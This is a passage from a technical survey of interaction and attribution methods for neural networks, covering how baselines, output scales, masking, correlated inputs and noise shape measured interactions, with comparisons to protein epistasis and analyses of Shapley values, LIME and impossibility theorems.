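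A later method, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Technical Report*, trains a second, baseline network on the test set and counts an interaction as generalisable if it is salient, with the same sign, in both networks. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea in their August 2026 study. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half, trained a VGG-16 on each half for 256 epochs, and measured how much of the interaction strength in one network also appeared in the other.

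The two networks shared more than 70% of the interaction strength at order one but only 32.75% at order six. Across all orders, they shared 42.7% of the positive strength and 31.6% of the negative. After only eight epochs, most of the strength was in orders one and two.

Overfitting to each half of the data would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences between networks. Suppose two networks with ten inputs have the same ten real interactions at order one and the same ten at order six, each 1.5 times the threshold for salience. Each network's dividends also have independent errors, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the threshold at order one. If the error variance doubles with each order, as it does when masked outputs vary independently, the standard deviation at order six is 1.4 times the threshold.

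The two networks then share 98% of their salient interactions at order one and 26% at order six. Most of the disagreement comes from the 200 sets of six inputs that have no real interaction, about half of which exceed the threshold by chance. Both networks have learned all the real interactions equally well, so the example shows that agreement at order six can be low even when real sixth-order structure is present. It does not estimate the noise in a VGG-16, part of which the AND-OR fit probably suppresses.

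As with the dictionaries for faces and motorbikes, some of the high agreement at order one is automatic, because there are only ten single inputs to choose from. Training two networks on the same half of the images from different starting weights would be a useful control. If they also shared only a third of the strength at order six, the difference in training images would explain little of the decline.

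### Recurrence across training runs

In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that high-order interactions appear during overfitting on only some examples, which they call confusing samples. They trained pairs of image networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compared the average interaction order of each test image in the two networks. The images with high-order interactions in one network were mostly different from those in the other.

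This is better evidence of fitted noise than high order alone, because a complex rule that the images require should appear on roughly the same images in both networks. But the comparison uses only each image's average order, so it does not show whether particular interactions recurred.

The study also found that two networks that shared only their first layer had similar confusing samples, even after training on disjoint sets of 1,000 images. This recurrence could come from the shared weights instead of common regularities in the data. Similarly, agreement between two fine-tuned versions of one language model may reflect the original model rather than the new data.

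### Interactions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on examples of the desired answers. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions in five language models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, during fine-tuning on data about emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions. They classified the interactions as preserved, removed or newly emerged.

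Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly of high order, their positive and negative effects almost cancelled, and hardly any of them appeared in a comparison model with a different architecture. The preserved interactions were mostly of low order, and in most cases more than half of their strength appeared in the comparison model. Afterward, many new high-order interactions emerged that largely cancelled one another, and the gap between training and test loss grew. According to the study, fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then mostly adds it.

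The definitions favour this conclusion. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every measurement, so preserved interactions tend to be strong, and strong interactions recur more often between models anyway. An interaction that falls below the threshold once and then returns counts as newly emerged from then on, so some apparently new interactions may be old ones that fluctuate around the threshold.

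Agreement with a different model is also a questionable standard for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning is supposed to teach something specific. A model fine-tuned on legal reasoning could learn a real rule about a combination of legal terms, but the rule would count as noise unless the comparison model had learned the same material.

In another test, the researchers predicted the correct next token from each group of interactions alone. Preserved interactions and those that emerged early gave lower test loss than removed interactions and those that emerged late. But in this test the log odds of the correct token are the sum of the group's effects, so the token's probability is one half if the effects cancel, and the loss is low if they are mostly positive. The result therefore largely repeats the finding that preserved interactions cancel less.

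The measurements still show that fine-tuning changes interactions quickly at first and then in a different way, but they don't establish that the later changes are useless. A more direct test would subtract the late interactions from the model's full score on new examples and check whether its predictions improve.

### High order and overfitting

He and colleagues go further and call non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap between training and test loss. This is hard to accept for many of these interactions because their effects cancel. The usual loss depends on the output for complete inputs, where all the AND and OR effects add up. If a group of interactions cancels exactly on a complete input, removing the group leaves the loss on that input unchanged. Only the part that doesn't cancel can widen the gap. The rest may be a by-product of overfitting that becomes visible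 when someone masks the inputs.

The three training phases that He and colleagues describe also weaken the case for linking high order to overfitting. In the first phase, the network loses spurious interactions and learns simple ones. In the second, it learns interactions of increasing order, and the test loss keeps falling, though more slowly. The test loss stalls or rises only in the third phase. Some of the more complex interactions learned in the second phase may therefore be useful, even if a smaller share of them generalises than of the simple ones.

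Some tasks require high-order interactions. In the artificial sequences of Rende and colleagues, tokens interact only in groups of four, and stopping training at the first plateau would have left real structure unlearned. High order alone is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, though it is a reason to ask for more evidence about an interaction, because chance produces so many high-order candidates.

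### Evidence that an interaction is learned

Planted interactions give the clearest evidence because the experimenter knows which rule the data contain. Planting a sixth-order rule in images would show whether the usual measurements can find it. Training two networks on separate halves of those images would also give a reference point for the 32.75% agreement in Tiny-ImageNet. If both networks applied the planted rule correctly to new images but shared only a third of the measured sixth-order strength, agreement at that level would not indicate overfitting. Random labels, as in the pure-noise experiment, provide the opposite reference point, where there is no rule to learn.

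The true interactions in natural data are unknown, but one can still test whether high-order interactions improve prediction. One trains a model limited to interactions up to order k and a similar model limited to order k+1, then compares their errors on held-out examples. If the second model is consistently more accurate, the data contain structure that the first could not use. The models should have similar numbers of weights, because a larger model may predict better for other reasons. This test concerns the data as a whole and doesn't verify any particular interaction in a given network.

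The most practical way to test whether a particular interaction is learned structure or fitted noise is to check whether it recurs across independent training runs. The networks should share no weights, and the same set of inputs should interact with the same sign more often than random sets of the same size. Testing on held-out examples then shows whether the interaction's effect helps predict the correct answer. An interaction that passes may still come from the masking procedure, because two networks can respond in the same way to the grey patches that replace parts of an image.

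## Interactions produced by the way they are measured

Two networks can show the same interaction only because the experimenter masked their inputs in the same way. Measuring interactions requires choosing a baseline, an output scale, a rule for removing inputs and a formula for combining the outputs. Each choice can create interactions, hide them or reverse their signs. Functions with a known formula show how large these effects can be.

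### The baseline

Suppose the output is the product x₁x₂x₃ and all three inputs equal 1. With a baseline of 0, masking any input makes the output 0, so the triple has a dividend of 1 and every other set has a dividend of 0. With a baseline of 1/2, masking an input halves the output, so the output is 1/8 with all three inputs masked, and 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with one, two and three inputs kept. The constant, the three single inputs, the three pairs and the triple now each have a dividend of 1/8.

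The extra terms come from expanding a product. If b is the baseline and m is 1 for a kept input and 0 for a masked one, the network receives b + (1−b)m in place of each input of 1. Multiplying three such factors gives one term for every subset of the three inputs, and all of them except the three-way term vanish only when b = 0.

| Baseline | Constant | Each single input | Each pair | Triple | Single inputs' share of Fourier variance |
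|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 43% |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 90% |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 8 | 0% |

The terms in each row add up to the same output, 1. Switching from dividends to Fourier coefficients doesn't avoid the problem. With a baseline of −1, masking an input flips the sign of the product, so the output is a pure parity function of which inputs are masked, and all its variance is at order three.

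*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result for products of the form w(x₁−δ₁)(x₂−δ₂)…, which vanish when any input equals its own value δ. If the baselines match these values, the product is a single interaction. If m of them don't match, it can become up to 2^m interactions, mostly of lower order. In the paper's example, two inputs of 3 and 4 have δ values of 2 and 3, so the pair's dividend is w and each input has a Shapley value of w/2. With both baselines set to 1, the dividends are −4w and −3w for the single inputs and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values become −w and 0, so the first input now seems to work against the output and the second seems irrelevant.

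Ren and colleagues conclude that the best baseline is the one that gives the simplest set of interactions, and propose learning it. They compare baselines using a ratio that rises with the strength of the interactions that survive masking or appear because of it, so a lower ratio is better. On handwritten digits, the ratio is 1.17 for zeros and 0.30 for average pixel values. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, zeros do better, with a ratio of 0.66 compared with 0.80 for averages. The learned baselines have the lowest ratio on both datasets, but this is partly because the method looks for baselines that remove interactions.

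The proposal also assumes that each input has one value at which it has no effect. In the function x₁x₂ + (x₁−1)x₃, the first product is zero when x₁ is 0 and the second is zero when x₁ is 1, so no single baseline for x₁ makes both zero. A network that uses the same image patch in several ways may have no neutral value for that patch.

### The output scale

Suppose a classifier's logit is −4 + 2a + 2b, where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding input is kept and 0 if it is masked. The two inputs don't interact in the logit, because each adds 2 whether the other is kept or masked. The probability is 0.018 with both masked, 0.119 with either one kept and 0.5 with both kept. The pair's interaction in the probability is therefore 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or 0.28.

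If the logit starts at 0 instead of −4, the same two inputs have an interaction of −0.28. Adding either input raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, which leaves little room for the other to raise it further. So on the probability scale, the same additive evidence looks like synergy for an unlikely class and redundancy for a likely one.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. In the invented review, "never" lowers the score when "fails" is masked and raises it when "fails" is present. An increasing transformation cannot turn a decrease into an increase, so none can make the effects of the two words additive. When an input changes the output in the same direction in every context and only the size of the change varies, the interaction may depend entirely on the scale.

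Geneticists have measured how much this matters for higher-order interactions. They call interactions between mutations *epistasis*, and often assume that the effects of independent mutations on fitness multiply. In *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) compare two ways of measuring departures from this rule. One takes the ratio of observed to expected fitness, whose logarithm is the dividend of log fitness. The other, which they call chimeric, takes the difference between the two, and so mixes a multiplicative expectation with an additive comparison.

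The two formulas always agree on the sign of a pairwise interaction. With random fitness values, however, they disagree on the sign for about 28% of triples and about 48% of fifth-order interactions, close to the 50% expected by chance. In real data on yeast, bacteria and proteins, Chitra and colleagues found that between 10% and 60% of higher-order interactions changed sign between the two formulas.

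The guarantee for pairs does not hold for every change of scale. If the output is 1 with both inputs masked, 2 with either one kept and 3.5 with both kept, the interaction is 0.5 on the raw scale but negative on the log scale. A study that reports only probabilities or only logits therefore does not show whether even its pairwise interactions would have the same signs on the other scale.

### Correlated inputs

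Replacing masked inputs with a fixed baseline, or averaging over their overall distribution, ignores how they depend on the inputs that are kept. The conditional method instead draws them from their distribution given the kept inputs. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but when inputs are correlated, it also changes what an interaction means.

Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal chance and have a correlation of 0.5, so they agree in three cases out of four. If the model is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs are 1, the average output given x₁ alone is 1.5, because x₂ then averages 0.5. The same holds for x₂. The full output is 2, so the functional ANOVA assigns the pair 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. The model is additive, so this −1 comes entirely from the correlation between the inputs.

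If we add a real interaction, 2x₁x₂, to the model, the full output is 4, the overall average is 1, and keeping either input by itself gives 2.5. The pair's term is then 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 0, because redundancy in the data exactly cancels synergy in the model.

| Model, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Pair's interaction, baseline 0 | Overall distribution | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
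| 2x₁x₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Drawing from the overall distribution gives 3 instead of 2 for the product because the starting level, with both inputs missing, still contains their correlation. Both the 3 and the 0 are calculated correctly. The conditional version measures how much each input reveals when the other is unknown. This depends on the data as much as on the model, so it can't by itself show whether the model combines the inputs.

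### Noise

If the masked outputs have independent errors of typical size s, a dividend of order k has a typical error of 2^(k/2) s. At order ten the error is 32 times s, as Chen and colleagues' result implies. A Fourier coefficient averages the errors, so with ten inputs its typical error is s/32 at every order.

The conversion between the two bases explains the extra error. A dividend of order k is, apart from its sign, 2^k times a sum of 2^(n−k) Fourier coefficients. Adding their independent errors and multiplying by 2^k again gives an error of 2^(k/2) s. This error also hinders search algorithms. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis for SPEX because an earlier algorithm based on dividends worked in theory but failed in practice when its basis amplified noise.

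The noise can come from rounding in a compressed model, from sampling when a baseline is random, or from irregular responses to strange inputs. It is not ordinary measurement error, because a trained network usually returns the same output each time it receives the same masked input. Suppose these errors are normally distributed with a typical size of 1% of the output range, and an interaction counts as salient above 2%. For ten inputs with no interactions, about 700 of the 1,013 sets of two or more would still have salient dividends. The same errors can produce the U-shaped curve of pair effects against context size.

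Zhang's group usually finds only a few dozen salient interactions, so either the errors in those experiments must have been much smaller than 1%, or the fitting procedure removed most of the errors. This noise therefore can't explain the short lists themselves, but it could explain many of their weak high-order entries, because errors grow fastest in those.

### Responses to the mask itself

Masking can change a network's behaviour, but the calculations so far take the masked outputs as given. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, on the results. When they removed half of each image at random, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions often changed even when they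 removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with the original object.

Black squares on a photograph look a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the pattern of masks. Such a response creates interactions. Suppose a picture has ten patches, and the network ignores their content but lowers the score of the original class by 1 for every masked patch beyond the fifth. Each single patch then has a dividend of 1, and the larger sets have the same dividends as the ten-input ReLU unit with a threshold of 5, with the signs reversed. A researcher would find 386 high-order interactions even though the network extracts nothing from the picture.

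Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. When they dropped patches, the transformer's predictions stayed spread evenly over the classes, and any changed predictions were usually for classes related to the original ones. Retraining the ResNet on images with half their patches blacked out also made it much more stable, but the retrained ResNet is a different network from the one a researcher wanted to explain.

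The bias affects explanations too. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a common attribution method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on masked inputs, with eight different baseline colours. For the ResNet, the patches ranked most important under one colour matched those under another little better than random patches would. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's answer no faster than removing random ones. LIME scores single patches, and interaction scores combine more masked outputs, so there is little reason to expect interaction scores to be more stable.

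In the newest work, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) look for a way to correct the bias from masking that needs less computation. In their example, a vision transformer correctly classifies a brain scan as a tumour, but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant regions are masked, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs, and find that it depends strongly on the share of the input that is masked. Their method leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear correction to its class scores. It reduced the bias in image models, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B and in decision-tree models for medical tables.

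A single linear correction, applied at every masking rate, mixes and rescales the class scores and adds constants. It can cancel a response to the number of masks that several scores share by subtracting one score from another, but if only one score contains the response, as in the invented example, it can't remove it without discarding that score. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, which avoids this limit. With ten patches, a separate constant for each number of masked patches would cancel all 386 interactions in the invented example. These constants could also add interactions of their own if they varied irregularly with the masking rate, because they would then have high-order differences.

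Another difficulty is that the correction learns to make the answer on a masked input match the answer on the complete one, even when the mask covers the tumour and the answer should change. Some of what the method treats as bias is therefore a proper response to missing evidence, so better agreement with the original answer doesn't prove that the corrected interactions are more accurate.

### A parallel dispute about proteins

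Protein genetics is a useful comparison because researchers don't have to mask any inputs. Biologists can build proteins with every combination of a few mutations and measure what each one does. The unmutated protein serves as the baseline, but every variant is a real molecule. If high-order interactions among mutations still depend on the method of analysis, unnatural inputs can't be the only reason for that dependence.

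Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that earlier studies overestimated high-order epistasis because they defined effects relative to one reference protein and didn't fully allow for nonlinear measurement scales. In an example with two mutations, single effects account for none of the variance with one reference and most of it with another, and the interaction between the mutations changes sign.

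Their alternative, reference-free analysis, defines the effect of an amino acid as the average value across all variants that contain it, minus the overall average. With two options per site, this is the Fourier expansion in another notation. They also fit an S-shaped curve that converts the sum of effects into the measured value, because instruments can't measure binding outside a certain range. They applied the method to 20 datasets with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants each.

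A model with single effects and the curve predicted a median of 91% of the variance among variants left out of the fit, and adding pairwise effects raised this to 96%. Without the curve, the figures were 59% and 87%, so the choice of scale accounts for much of the apparent epistasis. In the most extreme dataset, where 99.9% of the variants bound too weakly to measure, adding the curve raised the share of variance explained by single effects from 1% to 97%. When Park and colleagues instead computed effects as differences from one reference protein, models with up to three-way terms predicted a median of less than 20% of the variance among variants with more mutations.

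Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied to an earlier draft in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They pointed out that most of the original studies had fitted reference-based terms to all the variants by least squares, rather than calculating them by subtraction. A model fitted this way makes the same predictions as a reference-free model of the same order. For example, if a protein binds only when it has two particular mutations, the four measurements can be described with one reference-based term, a pairwise interaction of 1. They can also be described with four reference-free terms: a constant, two single effects and a pairwise term, all equal to 1/4.

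Dupic and colleagues have the better mathematical case on this point, at least for sites with two options and fits without penalties on the terms. But reference-based terms can have much larger errors than reference-free ones. With two options at each of n sites, Park and colleagues give the error variance of a reference-free effect as that of a single measurement divided by 2^n. The published version adds that a reference-based model cut off at a low order gives biased terms, because the fit adjusts them to account for the omitted interactions. For example, if two mutations allow binding only when both are present, an additive fit gives each a nonzero effect, although the true reference-based single effects are zero.

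Dupic and colleagues also object to judging interactions by explained variance. In their simulated proteins, third-order terms had the same total size as single and pairwise terms but added little to the variance explained. Such terms can still determine whether a protein can evolve from one form to another through single mutations that each leave it functional. For an antibody with 16 varying sites, they found that a fifth-order model best predicted left-out variants, and some fifth-order terms were as large as 0.5.

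They estimate the error of those terms at about 0.005. For a complete dataset of 65,536 variants, converting between the two bases gives a larger error, one eighth of the error of a single measurement. Even so, single measurements would need typical errors of about 1 for chance alone to bring the largest of the 4,368 fifth-order terms to 0.5. Errors that large seem unlikely in a dataset whose repeated measurements agree closely. Some high-order terms in this protein are therefore probably real on the scale that Dupic and colleagues use, although they add little to the overall variance.

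The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Dupic and colleagues simulated a twelve-site protein with single effects and four pairwise interactions. An additive model fitted to the simulated data produced a curve that looked like a measurement limit, so correcting for the curve would have hidden real interactions. They also argue that binding energies should already be additive, and that many variants with no detectable binding may lack several mutations that binding requires together. Park and colleagues would say that the single effects in these variants add up to binding too weak for the instrument to detect. When nearly all variants are below the detection limit, the data fit both explanations, and only a more sensitive instrument could distinguish them.

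Later work has not settled on one highest order of interaction. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* applied two noise-reduction methods to another antibody and found signal up to third order and only noise above it. The dispute shows that even complete measurements of real objects cannot determine the order of an interaction without a reason to prefer a particular reference and scale.

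### Two meanings of "artefact"

People call an interaction an artefact in two situations. In one, the interaction disappears when measured in another, equally reasonable way. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are table columns whose values range from 0 to 1, both 0 and 1/2 are natural baselines for their product. The pairwise terms of 1/8 then belong to the description, not the network. The same is true of the 0.28 on the probability scale and the many dividends needed to write out a simple OR.

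In the other situation, the network really computes the interaction, but the interaction only affects the output on inputs that never occur naturally. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data, and both are either +1 or −1. One network outputs the constant 1, and another outputs x₁x₂. They give the same output on every real example, yet with a baseline of 0 the second network has a pairwise interaction of 1. That interaction would matter on unusual inputs, but it doesn't explain any of the network's ordinary predictions.

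*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a general result that covers this example. If two models agree on all realistic inputs, conditional sampling gives them the same masked outputs, and therefore the same interactions. Fixed baselines and draws from the overall distribution guarantee this only if the models also agree on unrealistic inputs. Differences on unrealistic inputs can hide interactions as well as create them. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and Shapley values, and other work that used conditional sampling to uncover the hidden features.

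However, conditional sampling is not a general solution, because it mixes redundancy with synergy and requires a good model of the data, which is a large source of error for images and text. Researchers who want to predict what a network will do when part of its input is missing should remove input in the way it will be missing in practice, but those explaining an ordinary prediction should prefer interactions that also appear when realistic content replaces the masked parts.

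Changing the colour of the masks, or filling them with plausible image content, is a better test for separating these cases. Checking whether an interaction recurs across training runs does not tell them apart.

### What a careful study reports

A study should state its output, baseline and threshold so that others can repeat the measurement. Zhang and colleagues do this in their work on confusing samples, where they use the log odds of the correct class, each variable's average over examples as its baseline, and the group's usual 2% threshold. To show how much the results depend on these choices, a study also has to repeat its analysis with at least one other plausible baseline and on both logits and probabilities, and report how many interactions keep their sign. It should separately report interactions in which the direction of one input's effect depends on other inputs, because no increasing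 transformation of the output can remove them.

Dupic and colleagues recommend some useful checks before using a nonlinear scale to simplify the results. These are whether the output should be additive at all, whether the values are within the measurable range, whether a specific interaction could cause the curve, and whether the new scale gives a shorter model. For a network, the range check matters most when many masked inputs have probabilities close to 0 or 1.

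A study that masks inputs should also report how often the network predicts each class at every masking rate, and how its predictions change when only irrelevant parts of the input are masked. If the predictions shift towards one class in that case, the high-order interactions may come from the network's response to the masks.

When inputs are correlated, the analysis needs a control. One can run the same analysis on an additive function of the same inputs, which has no interactions. Any interaction that appears comes from the data or the removal rule, and its size gives a baseline for the interactions measured in the network.

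Noise is the easiest problem to quantify. Researchers can estimate s by recomputing the masked outputs with small changes that should make no difference, such as a slightly different shade of grey. They can then report an error of 2^(k/2) s for dividends of order k, adjusted if the errors are not independent, and leave out interactions that do not clearly exceed it. If a tenth-order dividend is 5% of the output range, s has to be well below 0.16% of that range for the dividend to clearly exceed its error.

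## What single-input attributions report when inputs interact

An attribution represents a network's 2^n masked outputs with n scores, so some different functions must get the same scores. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that attributions have a canonical definition only for linear models. In other models, the influence of one input depends on the values of the others, and each method handles that dependence differently.

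### Three functions with the same scores

Suppose a function has three inputs and outputs 0 when all are masked and 3 when all are present. It could add 1 for each input present, output 3 only when all three are present (3 × AND), or output 3 whenever at least one is present (3 × OR).

| Function | One input kept | Two kept | All kept | Shapley values | Drop from removing one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
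| Sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 × AND | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 3 × OR | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Each function is symmetric in its inputs, and Shapley values always add up to the difference between the complete and the fully masked output, so every score is 1. For the sum, this score equals the effect of removing one input. For the AND, removing one input has three times that effect, and for the OR, it has none.

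Two simpler measurements distinguish these functions. One is the effect of restoring an input when all other inputs are masked, and the other is the effect of removing it when all other inputs are present. These effects are 1 and 1 for the sum, 0 and 3 for the AND, and 3 and 0 for the OR. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) averages both effects over background examples and uses them to label each input of a prediction. An input is "standalone" if the effects match, "amplified" if the other inputs strengthen its effect, and "redundant" if they largely replace it. Further labels cover inputs whose effect the others switch off or reverse, and inputs with no relevant effect.

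On eight real tabular datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of inputs with nearly identical Shapley scores had different labels. This figure depends on where the thresholds between labels are set, since two inputs that behave almost alike can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. But the differences can be substantial. In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that smoking had a large effect by itself, and that its interaction with the other inputs changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

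For some functions, even two effects per input are not enough. Suppose the output is 3 when at least two of the three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Restoring one input when all are absent doesn't change the output, and neither does removing one when all are present. With a single fixed baseline, all three inputs would look inactive, although each again has a Shapley value of 1.

### Attributions as additive fits

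Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem, which Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, list among the standard ways to estimate them. The problem is to choose scores φ(i) that minimise

Σ w(S) (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i))²,

where the outer sum runs over the sets S and the inner sum over the inputs i in S. The scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅). A set of s inputs has the weight (n−1)/(C(n,s)·s·(n−s)), which is largest for maskings that keep almost nothing or almost everything. With three inputs, all six partial maskings have the same weight.

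For 3 × AND, the fitted scores predict an output of 1 with one input kept and 2 with two kept, but the true output is 0 in both cases. As a model of all eight masked outputs, these scores have an R squared of −0.90, which is worse than always guessing the average. An additive model that does not have to match the output for the complete input reaches 0.43, with a score of 3/4 for each input, but it predicts 1.5 for the complete input instead of 3. The OR gives the same two R squared values because it is the AND with keeping and masking exchanged.

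Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network. The methods differ in which variations of the example they fit and in how they measure the error. For the three functions, these choices change the scores a great deal:

| Method | Sum | 3 × AND | 3 × OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove one input at a time) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
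| Gradient at the complete input | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| LIME, all maskings weighted equally | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME, weight divided by 4 for each masked input | 1 | 1.92 | 0.12 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 |

LIME gives more weight to maskings that are close to the complete input. The faster the weight falls with distance, the closer LIME's scores come to those of occlusion. In the second LIME row, the scores for the AND and the OR differ, but a sum in which each input adds 1.92 would get the same scores as the AND.

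A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, so the functions must also be defined between 0 and 1. The table uses 3abc for the AND and 3 − 3(1−a)(1−b)(1−c) for the OR. The gradient of the OR is zero because the other two inputs already hold the output at its maximum. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that summing gradients over the regions of an image can approximate LIME's scores, but that the gradient at a single point may give a poor linear approximation of a complicated function.

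Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Along this line the gradient of the AND is 3t², with t running from 0 to 1, and the gradient of the OR is 3(1−t)². Both average 1, so Integrated Gradients agrees with the Shapley value here. The two methods differ for a²b with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output is zero unless both are present, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two such methods is weak evidence that either describes the network well.

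Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation fits a network well on one set of variations, there is another set on which its error is at least the network's distance from the nearest linear model. For both the AND and the OR, even the best linear model is off by 1, a third of the output range, on some masking. A better method can therefore move the error to maskings that matter less, but it can't remove it. The bound is zero when the network is itself linear, because one explanation can then be right everywhere.

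### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) measure what the additive fit leaves out for each input. They treat the 2^n maskings of n inputs as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two maskings that differ by one input. For an input i, they assign each edge that adds i the resulting change in the output, and assign every other edge zero.

If i has the same effect in every context, some function on the corners has exactly these differences along the edges. Otherwise no function does, and the method finds the one whose differences are closest by least squares. That function's value at the full corner minus its value at the empty corner is the Shapley value of i. The errors on the edges are the *Shapley residual* of i, which is zero exactly when i doesn't interact with any other input.

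To compare inputs, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual by the length of the original list of changes. The square of this ratio is an average of 1 − 1/|T| over all sets T that contain i, weighted by their squared Fourier coefficients. This value is 0 for single-input effects, 1/2 for pairs and 2/3 for triples.

The ratio is 0 for the sum and 0.65 for both the AND and the OR. A nonzero ratio shows that the scores of 1 leave out interactions, but it does not distinguish an input that needs the others from one that the others can replace. The full residual does distinguish them, because the AND changes only on the edge where an input completes the set, and the OR changes only on the edge where an input is added to the empty set.

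Residuals of sets can also show which inputs interact. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where every input equals 1 and averages 0 in the data. Every input has a Shapley value of 1 in both functions. In the second function, x₁ has a residual of zero while x₂ and x₃ do not, so only x₂ and x₃ interact. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ add up to zero, which means the pair doesn't interact with x₁.

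In an example with real data, a decision tree uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one reading at ten o'clock, the light level raises the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. Light's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04. This makes light appear unimportant, although the prediction from the hour alone would be 0.25 instead of 0.01.

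Computing residuals exactly requires the model's output for all 2^n ways of masking its n inputs, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 inputs. With conditional sampling, correlations in the data also produce residuals, even if the model is additive. Kumar and colleagues do not test whether the warning helps people make better decisions.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger negative result for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its baseline level, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

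Suppose someone wants to tell from the scores alone whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. The theorem assumes that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the example hardly restricts its behaviour farther away, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region that the question is about. Under these assumptions, a model whose output would rise and a model whose output would fall can have identical scores. Any rule for guessing from the scores gives the same answer for both models, so it does no better than random guessing.

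Even with a single input, an attribution score that satisfies completeness may not show whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output. Suppose two models each take one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

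The theorem therefore concerns a different weakness from the one in the AND and OR examples, and it does not prove that interactions make attributions useless. These scores can fail even for a fully additive model if its response to each input is curved. If the only input is a word that is either kept or masked, there are no values in between, and the score gives the word's effect exactly.

The result is also a worst case, establishing that some models in a rich class have misleading scores, but not that most trained networks do. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient does show what a small enough change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it.

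Correlated inputs cause another problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear, for example when one table column is a multiple of another. Which column in such a pair ranks higher is effectively random. This problem, too, can occur without interactions, because two training runs of a linear model could put the weight on different columns. Caraker and colleagues verified the result with the proof checker Lean and propose averaging Shapley scores over several models.

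### Error bounds for per-input scores

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any set of per-input scores can predict the effects of removing inputs. The paper studies self-attributing networks, which are designed to make predictions by summing scores, but the mathematics applies to any additive explanation of a single output.

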